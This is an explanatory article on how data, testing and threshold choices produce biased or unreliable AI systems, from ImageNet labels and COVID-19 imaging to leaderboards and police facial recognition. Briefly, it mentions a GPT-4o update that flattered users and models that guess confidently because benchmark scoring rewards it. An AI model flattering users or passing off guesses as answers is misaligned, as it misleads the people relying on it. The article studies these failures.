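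Whether to call this prejudice is partly a matter of taste. Thinking that women look cheerful is hardly hatred, but seeing anger more readily in men's faces treats them as suspect, and some companies use software to read job applicants' expressions in video interviews. AffectNet's creators also used a model trained on the human labels to label roughly 540,000 more images, and the new labels also showed the difference between men and women.

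### ImageNet's words for people

Sometimes the list of labels is flawed before labelling begins. ImageNet's creators took their list from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. They collected candidate pictures for each noun from search engines, then paid online workers to click on the ones that matched. The finished dataset had over 14 million images in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which were kinds of people.

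WordNet was not written for labelling photographs. It contained slurs, and words such as "philanthropist" that describe nothing visible. In 2009 the ImageNet team removed the categories whose definitions were marked as offensive, but many offensive categories remained. A decade later, Yang and colleagues, who included some of ImageNet's creators, asked twelve graduate students to review the person categories again. The students judged 1,593 of them unsafe, either because the word is offensive or because applying it to a stranger could be offensive, as with words for religion or sexual orientation. Those categories contained about 600,000 images. Yang and colleagues considered only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories to be visual.

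The workers who labelled the pictures had little chance to keep stereotypes out of the data. They were told to pick the images that showed a concept that had already been chosen. For a category like "philanthropist", they could only pick people who looked to them like philanthropists, so the label recorded a stereotype.

Accounts differ on who prompted the clean-up. In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford released ImageNet Roulette, which was trained on the person categories and labelled people's photographs, often insultingly. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the program "a provocation". Smithsonian Magazine reported that the ImageNet team announced the removal shortly after the program went viral, and Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, used the headline to link the removal to the art project. In their announcement of 17 September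 2019, Yang and colleagues wrote that the work was solely theirs and had started on 1 September 2018.

If that date is right, ImageNet Roulette can't have prompted the project, though it may well have affected when the team announced it. The artists said they welcomed the team's recognition of the problem but disagreed about what to do next. ImageNet has since removed 2,702 person categories, nearly all of them, from the full dataset.

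The harm these labels did outside the gallery is harder to determine. Most researchers use a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), and the removal didn't affect it. According to Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, researchers have rarely used the person categories. ImageNet Roulette showed what a model trained on them would do, but not that any product used such a model.

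### Plain mistakes

Many labels are wrong because someone clicked too fast or couldn't tell two breeds of dog apart, not because of prejudice. An audit of ten test sets by Northcutt and colleagues in 2021 showed that such mistakes can change which model scores best. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives newer figures for ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 images that researchers have used for years to compare vision models. By the most recent human relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, and by an earlier relabelling, 15.7% are. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

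Another 30% of the images show several objects that each match a different label. Guo counts these images as correctly labelled, but a model is still marked wrong if it correctly identifies an object other than the one in the image's assigned label.

When a test becomes too easy, people often build a harder one by keeping only the images that good models get wrong, which they assume are difficult. This also keeps mislabelled images, because a good model is marked wrong when it correctly names a cat that someone has labelled as a dog. Guo examined the 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. Guo's numbers imply that about a fifth of all the wrongly labelled images survived this filter, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the surviving images were correctly labelled pictures of a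 single object, which is what the filter was supposed to find.

The same thing has happened in a published test. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a strong model failed on even after 324 attempts at zooming and cropping. Of its images taken from ImageNet, 32% have no correct answer among the accepted ones. Its builders had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, so they knew about the problem but underestimated it. ImageNet-A, another test built from failures, seems less affected, with about 10% wrong labels. After the filtering, people reviewed its images and kept only clear pictures of a single object, which probably helped.

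These errors are in the answers used for scoring, so they don't directly make a product fail, but they make it harder to know which model is better. The effect can be small. When Guo rescored models on the corrected part of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy changed by about one percentage point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

### What counts as a scratch

If people disagree about the labels for 14% of photographs of everyday objects, factory inspectors probably disagree too. Their judgements are often harder, because there may be no right answer about whether a faint mark on a metal part is a defect until somebody sets a standard. Inspectors also get tired and distracted, as Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) note when comparing people with machines in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*. A machine applies its standard more consistently,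 but that standard will be muddled if the machine learned from inconsistent labels.

Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, describe the inspection of small, shiny metal parts at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Inspectors used to look at each picture and type their observations and verdict into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet didn't record exactly where each inspector had seen a problem, so there was no good way to compare inspectors' judgments. The team has built software that records these locations, but leaves formally measuring the inspectors' consistency to future work.

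Measuring agreement between inspectors needs some care, because most parts are fine. The laboratory's labelled set has 1,360 images, and inspectors rejected 119 of them, or about 9%. Two inspectors who each rejected 9% of the parts at random would agree on 84% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance. If two inspectors agreed on 90% of the parts, kappa would be only (0.90 − 0.84)/(1 − 0.84), or a little under 0.4.

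Experts who agree that a part has a scratch, and roughly where it is, may still draw different outlines around it. The usual score for comparing two outlines is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose one inspector draws a scratch as a strip 100 pixels long and 4 wide, and another includes the faint edges and makes it 8 wide. The outlines share 400 pixels out of 800, for a score of 0.5. A model that copied the first inspector perfectly would also score 0.5 against the second, even though it had found every scratch. Szklarzewski and colleagues therefore also measure the distance between the centres of the two outlines, which is zero in this example.

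Doubtful labels may have affected their models too. The team tested 19 defect detectors that learn only from pictures of good parts and report anything unusual. Detectors with very different designs all did worse than they usually do on cleaner data, which made the team suspect that some of the "good" pictures were mislabelled. They ran every model on its own training images, marked each image that at least six models classified as abnormal, and retrained the models without those images.

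The results were mixed. On one set of parts, a model called PatchCore improved from 0.50 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On another set, a model called CFlow fell from 0.72 to 0.31. The test sets were tiny (the one on which PatchCore improved had ten defective parts), so neither change is strong evidence. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The models would also flag an unusual but good part, and removing it from training would teach a model to reject others like it. This is a reason to have an inspector look at the marked images before anyone deletes them.

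### Biased programmers or biased data

The errors described so far came from people who chose, collected or labelled the data. Another popular theory is that errors come from the programmers, who are mostly men and may pass their own prejudices on to what they build. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested the two theories against each other in a randomised experiment with about 400 AI engineers. Roughly 80% were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

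Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from the kind of details found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also ran the programs on pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex, to see whether the prediction changed.

One group of engineers received representative training data. The other three received a skewed sample of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call this sample a "dataset of convenience" in the trial's registration. Of these three groups, one got no further help, one got a reminder that the data might be biased, and one got the reminder and a short guide to correcting for a skewed sample. The researchers also randomly varied the incentives for accuracy within every group.

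Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But about a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with good data worked longer hours and responded more to the incentives, presumably because an extra hour of work achieved more. The effects of bad data and poor effort are therefore hard to separate, since bad data is one cause of poor effort.

Women, members of minorities, and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers didn't write noticeably less biased programs. But two men's errors tended to be similar, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. This is a reason to have mixed teams, even if no member is less biased than the others.

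The evidence against the "biased programmer" theory is weaker than the evidence for the "biased data" theory. The researchers could assign data at random but not an engineer's sex, race or attitudes, and only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. The engineers also had little opportunity to act on prejudice, because they were given a fixed target and a finished dataset. In a real project, an engineer might choose the target or decide whom to sample, and a stereotype could do more damage there. The task used tables of personal details, so it's unclear how well the result applies to images.

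The cheap remedies had limited success. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but had little effect on the bias. The technical guide helped the engineers who understood it, but most of those who received it didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of the engineers who had received only the reminder.

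## Testing that fails to find the errors

Bad data does more harm because testing doesn't reliably expose it. Wrong labels in the test set are one reason, but a system that doesn't work can also pass a test with perfect labels.

### Test images too much like the training images

A test on images held back from training gives a fair estimate of how well a model will work in practice only if those images are really new to the model and resemble those it will be used on.

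Data leakage means that test data, or information about them, get into training. Suppose a hospital has several X-rays of each patient, and a developer divides the images at random into a training set and a test set. Many patients will have images in both, so the model can do well on the test by recognising a patient's ribs or pacemaker. As an invented example, suppose the model gets 75% of unfamiliar images right. If a fifth of the test images are near-copies of training images and it gets all of those right, its measured accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. Putting all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this and takes almost no extra work.

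A shortcut cue is a feature of an image that correlates with the right answer in the collected data but not when the system is in use. If the training and test images come from the same source, both contain the cue, so a model that relies on it still scores well on the test. The standard defence is external validation, which tests the model on data from places or people not involved in its development.

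Research on COVID-19 in 2020 made most of these mistakes at once. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models that diagnosed the disease from chest X-rays and CT scans or predicted its course. Of the 2,212 studies found, 415 looked relevant and 61 were documented well enough for a full review (62 in the published version, according to Healthcare in Europe). The reviewers judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

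Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a set of pneumonia X-rays in which every patient was between one and five years old. The COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can get a near-perfect score on such data by telling children from adults. On an adult ward, that model would report COVID-19 in everyone.

Other cues are harder to see. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment by Maguolo and a co-author, who removed the lungs from the images and trained models on what was left. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random positive image above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.9997 at identifying which collection an image came from, and 0.68 at diagnosing COVID-19.

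The public datasets also overlapped, because people combined existing ones and redistributed them under new names. Roberts and colleagues call the results "Frankenstein datasets". One team trained on two datasets, then reported external validation on a third that already included both. Of the 61 papers, 47 used only internal validation and 12 used a truly external test set.

The reviewers read the papers but did not run the models, so they could conclude only that nobody had shown a model to be fit for use. A few of the models may have worked. The reviewers also excluded 258 papers, including some from leading journals, because they were poorly documented.

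Most of the bad tests were avoidable, though some of the bad models may not have been. Images of COVID-19 were scarce in early 2020, and 19 of the 32 diagnostic models whose training data the reviewers could count were trained on fewer than 2,000 images. That shortage may have made it impossible to build a good model for a while. But X-rays of adults with ordinary pneumonia existed long before the pandemic, and anyone could have looked up the ages of the patients in the comparison set. Roberts and colleagues blame many of the bad tests on the urgency of the crisis and poor application of machine learning.

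Thin testing also occurs in AI products that regulators have authorised. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. According to public records, 505 had a clinical performance study and 218 had none. The records were unclear about the other 180. Even when a study exists, outsiders may not be able to judge it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found studies for 13 of the 43 devices that makers had recalled, and details of the study design for only four of those 13.

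### Checking only the unwelcome results

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes. In a development team, it can affect which results get a second look. People search for a bug when a score is disappointing, but they tend to move on when it is pleasing.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90%. One test run in five contains a mistake that adds five points to the score, and another one in five contains a mistake that subtracts five. A team that checks every run, or no run, reports 90% on average. A team that checks only the low scores corrects the mistakes that lower the score but misses those that raise it. It reports 95% a fifth of the time and 90% otherwise, for an average of 91%, even if no one is dishonest.

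Tuning has a similar problem, because someone has to decide when to stop. Suppose the team tests on 400 images and needs 92% to get approval. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) is 1.5 points, and the model will reach 92% by luck about one time in ten. If the team keeps adjusting the model, tests up to ten versions and stops as soon as one passes, the chance of passing by luck rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice the chance would be lower, since versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same images.

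Careful teams tune on one set of images and save another for a single final test. It is hard to tell from papers whether most teams do this. Roberts and colleagues rejected 215 deep-learning papers for poor documentation, and 132 of those didn't adequately explain how the final model had been chosen. Even if each team is careful, a field can also overfit to a public dataset, because hundreds of teams try methods on it and others copy whatever scores well.

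The arithmetic is certain, but there is much less evidence on how often developers behave like this. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) connects confirmation bias and other habits of judgment to particular steps in building an AI system, mostly by analogy. It starts from research by Tversky, Kahneman and others on how people judge under uncertainty, then identifies steps at which a developer could make the same mistakes. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a team with code review and a deadline.

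Cowgill and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on AI engineers in which they varied the training data, reminders and incentives. Reminding the engineers that the data might be biased did little to reduce the bias in their programs. The experiment did not vary whether a test result was welcome, but telling a team to beware of confirmation bias may also do little.

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though some testers were uneasy about it. This is probably the closest thing to a real case of a team trusting good test scores because of its own preference, although a team with no preference might also have trusted them.

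Tests can miss an error when the test data has the same gaps as the training data. Vakali and Tantalaki give the example of a smile detector trained and tested on sets with too few Asian faces. The overall score looks fine, so the team has no reason to investigate.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. If a company tests ten equally good versions, their scores will still differ by chance. Each score has about a 93.3% chance of being no more than 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the chance that this holds for all ten is 0.933¹⁰, or almost exactly one half. The other half of the time, the best score will be more than 1.5 standard errors too high.

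| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |

The table assumes that the chance errors are independent and follow a bell curve. It includes 27 because Meta tested that many private variants on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The organisers turn the votes into a ranking, which had become the best-known ranking of chatbots. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested its 27 in the period before it released Llama 4, in the spring of 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. No academic laboratory seems to have tested any.

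To test how much a developer can gain by submitting several copies of a model and keeping the best score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is roughly ten points, and a 17-point gap between two identical models is not unusual. By the same estimate, the best score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

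They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may be real. Choosing the better of two candidates is ordinary product development, and nobody should object to it. The trouble is with publishing the score that decided the choice, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. A new round of votes, taken after the choice, would remove the luck. (Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but they give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another, so the experiments are a safer guide.)

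Private testing also gave companies more of the public's questions to train their models on. By the same study's estimates, OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly published weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from the site's questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. This is close to data leakage, although it does not require anyone to copy test answers.

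Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that their model seemed to appear less often than others. Their commercial interest is a reason to treat the study with care, but the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. More importantly, the researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so it is unknown how much selection raised Llama 4's published score. They acknowledge that the organisers, who began as an academic project, may have reached the arrangement gradually, through a series of concessions that large companies had an obvious commercial reason to accept.

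### Scoring that rewards a guess

A ranking can also go wrong when everyone reports every score honestly, if the scoring rule itself rewards the wrong behaviour. The clearest example concerns hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that chatbots state with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected scores are:

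- Answering: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
- Saying "I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore beats admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is 1 in 365, as with a stranger's birthday. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) described the same flaw in four other well-known benchmarks.

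One remedy, long used in school exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and the
probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of chatbots that look up documents before they answer, deducted four points for a wrong answer, so answering raised the expected score only when a chatbot was more than 80% likely to be right.

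OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last column below subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

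By accuracy, the model that is wrong three times out of four wins.

Part of the problem is a technical limit. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which has only learned to predict text will make errors even if its training data contain none. It can learn grammar from patterns, but no pattern reveals a birthday mentioned only once on the whole internet. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, such a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. But a model doesn't have to answer when it lacks the information, and the way people trained and graded it is at least partly why it states a birthday anyway.

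It is still unclear how large a part benchmarks play. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two by experiment. Companies can also choose to release models with lower scores. OpenAI released the model that declines half the questions, although it scored two points lower. Kalai and colleagues' algebra is correct, but three of the four worked at OpenAI, and a company that builds chatbots benefits when the blame falls on benchmarks, many of which other people wrote.

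*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple fix on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they didn't. Over 4,326 questions, all four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a team that cares about accuracy would reject the fix. When the questions stated the scoring rule, including the credit for not answering, using the fix became worthwhile.

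### Recalls of medical devices

Regulators could require better tests. In the United States, however, nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), under which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective test on people, which would follow new patients instead of reusing old records.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Makers began 43.4% of the 182 recalls within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

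Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Those companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing companies to launch too quickly, but say this needs further study.

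Nothing in the data measures investor pressure. Large public companies probably also sell more units and more complicated machines, and have more staff to follow up complaints, all of which would produce more recalls even if their testing were equally good. A recall is a doubtful measure of how bad a device is anyway, since somebody has to notice the fault first. A poorly tested program that few hospitals use, and nobody monitors, may never be recalled.

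Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware. In the later study of 903 devices, Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can be recalled for an electrical fault unrelated to AI.

Ren and colleagues' unadjusted figures are much like the earlier ones. Makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjustment, most of the difference disappears. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures is several times the gap between them. For devices with missing information about studies, the hazard of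 recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues count this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above one.

But the model may adjust for too much. It also adjusts for whether users or makers had reported problems with a device by August 2024, without separating reports made before a recall from those made after it. If poor testing leads to faults, faults to reports, and reports to a recall, then adjusting for the reports hides part of the effect of poor testing. The statistical method is also designed to shrink weak effects towards zero. The true effect probably lies somewhere between the two studies' estimates, but 43 recalled devices are too few to show where.

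The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the study by Lee and colleagues. Those numbers come from the FDA's public databases, so the difficulty may be in matching devices to recalls.

The FDA has moved faster on rules for updating devices than on rules for testing them. On 18 August 2025 it issued final guidance on plans for future changes (Yoo, 2025). A maker can describe planned updates in advance and then make them without a new application for each one, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. Broader guidance, on managing an AI device throughout its life and on what evidence to submit, came out as a draft in January 2025. The Federal Register notice described it as neither final nor for implementation. The FDA later put it on the "B-list" of guidance it planned to finalise, and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*,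 a consultant's guide (Chen, 2026), still listed it as a draft in May 2026. Lee and colleagues go further than either document by proposing that the FDA require prospective tests or let a clearance lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

### Tests that have caught errors

Some of the best checks are easy to run. One is to remove the part of the image that should matter, as Maguolo did with the lungs. A model that can still "diagnose" the disease must be using a shortcut. Roberts and colleagues recommend a related check for COVID-19 models: running them on X-rays taken before the disease existed. Nobody has to label these images, because every detection is a false positive.

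Buolamwini and Gebru found the errors in face software by reporting results separately for each group, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in a cost-based score by using a second measure of the goal. It probably helped in both cases that the researchers were outsiders with no reason to stop testing once the average looked good.

Submitting the same model to a ranking twice shows how much of a lead is noise, and penalizing wrong answers shows which models are guessing. Publishing every variant's score would make it much harder for companies to benefit from a lucky score. Singh and colleagues recommend this, along with limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

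The argument for external validation is the strongest, and makers of automated cars test on public roads for much the same reason. Direct evidence that external validation prevents harm is weaker. Roberts and colleagues recommend it but didn't test whether it works, and the recall studies can't show how many faults a clinical study would have caught. External validation also depends on somebody checking that the outside data really come from outside, which the team with the overlapping datasets evidently didn't do.

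Sambasivan and colleagues heard about eye-disease models that failed on dusty images. Testing the models on a few hundred pictures from the clinics' own cameras, without cleaning off the dust first, would probably have revealed the fault before any patient relied on the results.

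## Setting the threshold: who bears the cost of each kind of error

A good test shows how many errors of each kind a system makes at each threshold, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. The best choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error, and in practice the choice also depends on who bears them.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose an inspection system gives each part a probability *p* of being bad. Rejecting the part is a mistake only if it is good, and passing it is a mistake only if it is bad. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (rejecting a good part) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (passing a bad one). The expected costs are:

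- Rejecting the part: (1 − *p*) × C_FP
- Passing the part: *p* × C_FN

Rejecting the part costs less when the second line is larger than the first, which happens when *p* is greater than C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if they are equal and 10% if a missed defect costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The formula doesn't include how rare defects are, because *p* already takes that into account.

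The rule needs a probability, but many systems produce only a score. When a face-matching program gives two pictures a score of 0.8, the score measures how similar they look. It doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that they show the same person. We can still compare two thresholds by counting the errors each one produces. In the earlier gun-detector example, the lower threshold found three more guns but added 180 false alarms, so it is worth using only if missing a gun does more than 60 times as much harm as a false alarm.

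### A factory that pays 6 of the 96

Suppose scrapping a good part costs 4 and shipping a bad one costs 96, counting the effects on everyone. The best threshold is 4/(4 + 96), so the factory should scrap any part with more than a 4% chance of being bad.

Now suppose the factory pays only 6 of the 96, to replace the part, and its customers bear the other 90 in broken machines and lost work. The best threshold for the factory is then 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. It saves money by shipping parts with between a 4% and a 40% chance of being bad, even though scrapping them would cost less for the factory and its customers combined. The table shows what happens to 1,000 parts that each have a 20% chance of being bad.

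| Decision | Factory pays | Customers pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap all 1,000 | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Ship all 1,000 | 1,200 | 18,000 | 19,200 |

The factory saves 2,000 by shipping, and its customers lose 18,000.

An engineer who minimises the costs in the factory's own accounts will arrive at 40%, and may never have seen the figure of 96. This can happen even with perfect labels and exact probabilities, and nobody in this example lies, rushes or misunderstands the software. The extra bad parts would disappear if someone changed one setting, so their cause is human, and here purely economic, even though from outside they look like the result of a weak defect detector.

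A better detector would help somewhat, because it would be unsure about fewer parts, but the factory would keep the same threshold. Making the factory pay more for bad parts would lower the threshold. If a warranty raised its share from 6 to 36, for example, its best threshold would fall to 10%. Customers who notice bad parts and buy elsewhere have a similar effect, so the problem should be worst where the people who suffer from an error can't trace it or can't leave.

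Conversely, someone who is blamed for every missed defect but doesn't pay for scrapped parts will want a threshold close to zero. Police forces that use facial recognition are in roughly this position. A missed suspect may leave a case unsolved, whereas a false match takes up some of an officer's time, and most of the remaining harm falls on the person wrongly identified.

### Testing the police's software

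British police can search about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. An operator uploads a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and the software lists the most similar faces. The operator can limit the length of the list. A threshold excludes faces that aren't similar enough, and without one every search would return somebody.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some pictures were like custody photographs, and others were selfies or ordinary snapshots. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with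 roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the same volunteer. In 3,914 others it didn't, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false positive. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table gives the results at five thresholds as counts per 10,000 searches of each kind.

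| Threshold | In the database: found | In the database: missed | Not in the database: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9,980 | 20 | 3,260 |
| 0.75 | 9,950 | 50 | 1,310 |
| 0.80 | 9,900 | 100 | 270 |
| 0.85 | 9,740 | 260 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 9,190 | 810 | 0 |

The averages hide very large demographic differentials. Here are the false positives per 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database:

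| Group | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 240 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian | 1,860 | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Black | 2,370 | 550 | 60 | 0 |
| Black men | 620 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 3,850 | 990 | 120 | 0 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the differences at 0.80, but their exact size is uncertain. The figure of 4 for white people seems to come from a single false positive. The figure for Black women comes from 60 volunteers, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 480 to 1,500.

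A single threshold therefore gives different groups very different bargains. Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 180 true matches per 10,000 for white people and prevents only 4 false ones. For Black women, it loses 140 true matches and prevents 870 false ones. A police force that looked only at its results for white people would see almost no reason to raise the threshold. (Giving each group its own threshold is one possible response, though it can bring different measures of fairness into conflict.)

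Raising the threshold further creates a different, smaller inequality. Among people who are in the database, the software at 0.90 misses about 2% of Asian people, 9% of white people and 13% of Black people.

### What a zero leaves open

Finding no false positives in 3,914 searches doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *r* and the searches are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *r*)³⁹¹⁴, which falls below 5% once *r* is above about 8 in 10,000. So the test rules out rates much higher than that, but not a rate of 5 in 10,000.

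The searches weren't independent, because they all came from the same 401 people. The software may repeatedly confuse a few people's faces with others, so it is safer to count people than searches. Zero errors among 401 people is compatible with an error rate of up to about 75 in 10,000. For Black women alone, the same calculation allows a rate of up to nearly 500 in 10,000.

The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so each search includes many more strangers who might look similar. The software's wrong matches usually come from the same group as the person in the search picture, so the mix of groups matters too. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, about 69% of the people are white men and 1% are Black women. If the database has the same mix, it holds around 13 million pictures of white men, over 400 times as many as in the test, but only about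 190,000 of Black women, or six times as many. The test therefore probably understates how many false positives a real search produces at a given threshold, especially for white men, and overstates the ratio of false positives between groups.

The test pictures were also in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a CCTV still may be far worse. The laboratory notes that poorer images can change the scores of both true and false matches, so the threshold may need resetting. At best, the zero shows that 0.90 is a very safe setting for good photographs and a database of this size.

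### Raised, then lowered a month later

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, upgraded the software in 2021. In the ministry's own tests the following year, the software produced seven times as many correct matches as before, but it also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its results varied between ethnic groups. The Home Office commissioned independent testing in the winter of 2023.

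According to police chiefs' documents cited by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month because forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads.

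Raising the threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, so roughly 10,500 fewer would return a potential match each month. According to the documents, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but has a significant negative effect on operations. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now of limited benefit.

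The bias became public in December 2025, more than a year later. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of it only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office and the police chiefs wouldn't tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold is in use, but a likely range can be inferred from the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The *Summary* reports that, at the police's setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, a threshold of 0.85 finds only 97.4%, so the police's setting is probably 0.80 or lower. False positives for Black women rise from 990 per 10,000 at 0.80 to 3,850 at 0.75, which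 is also consistent with the 99% figure. The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

Nothing in these documents suggests that anyone wanted more false matches of Black women. The forces wanted leads, and they could see immediately when the number of leads fell. A false match is much harder to see in the figures because it looks like a lead until somebody rules it out. Similarly, most of the cost of a bad part never appears in the factory's accounts. But the chiefs knew that the extra false matches would affect some groups more than others, and they went back to the lower threshold anyway. Whether that was prejudice depends on whether the word covers a willingness to let other people bear a known harm, or only a low opinion of them.

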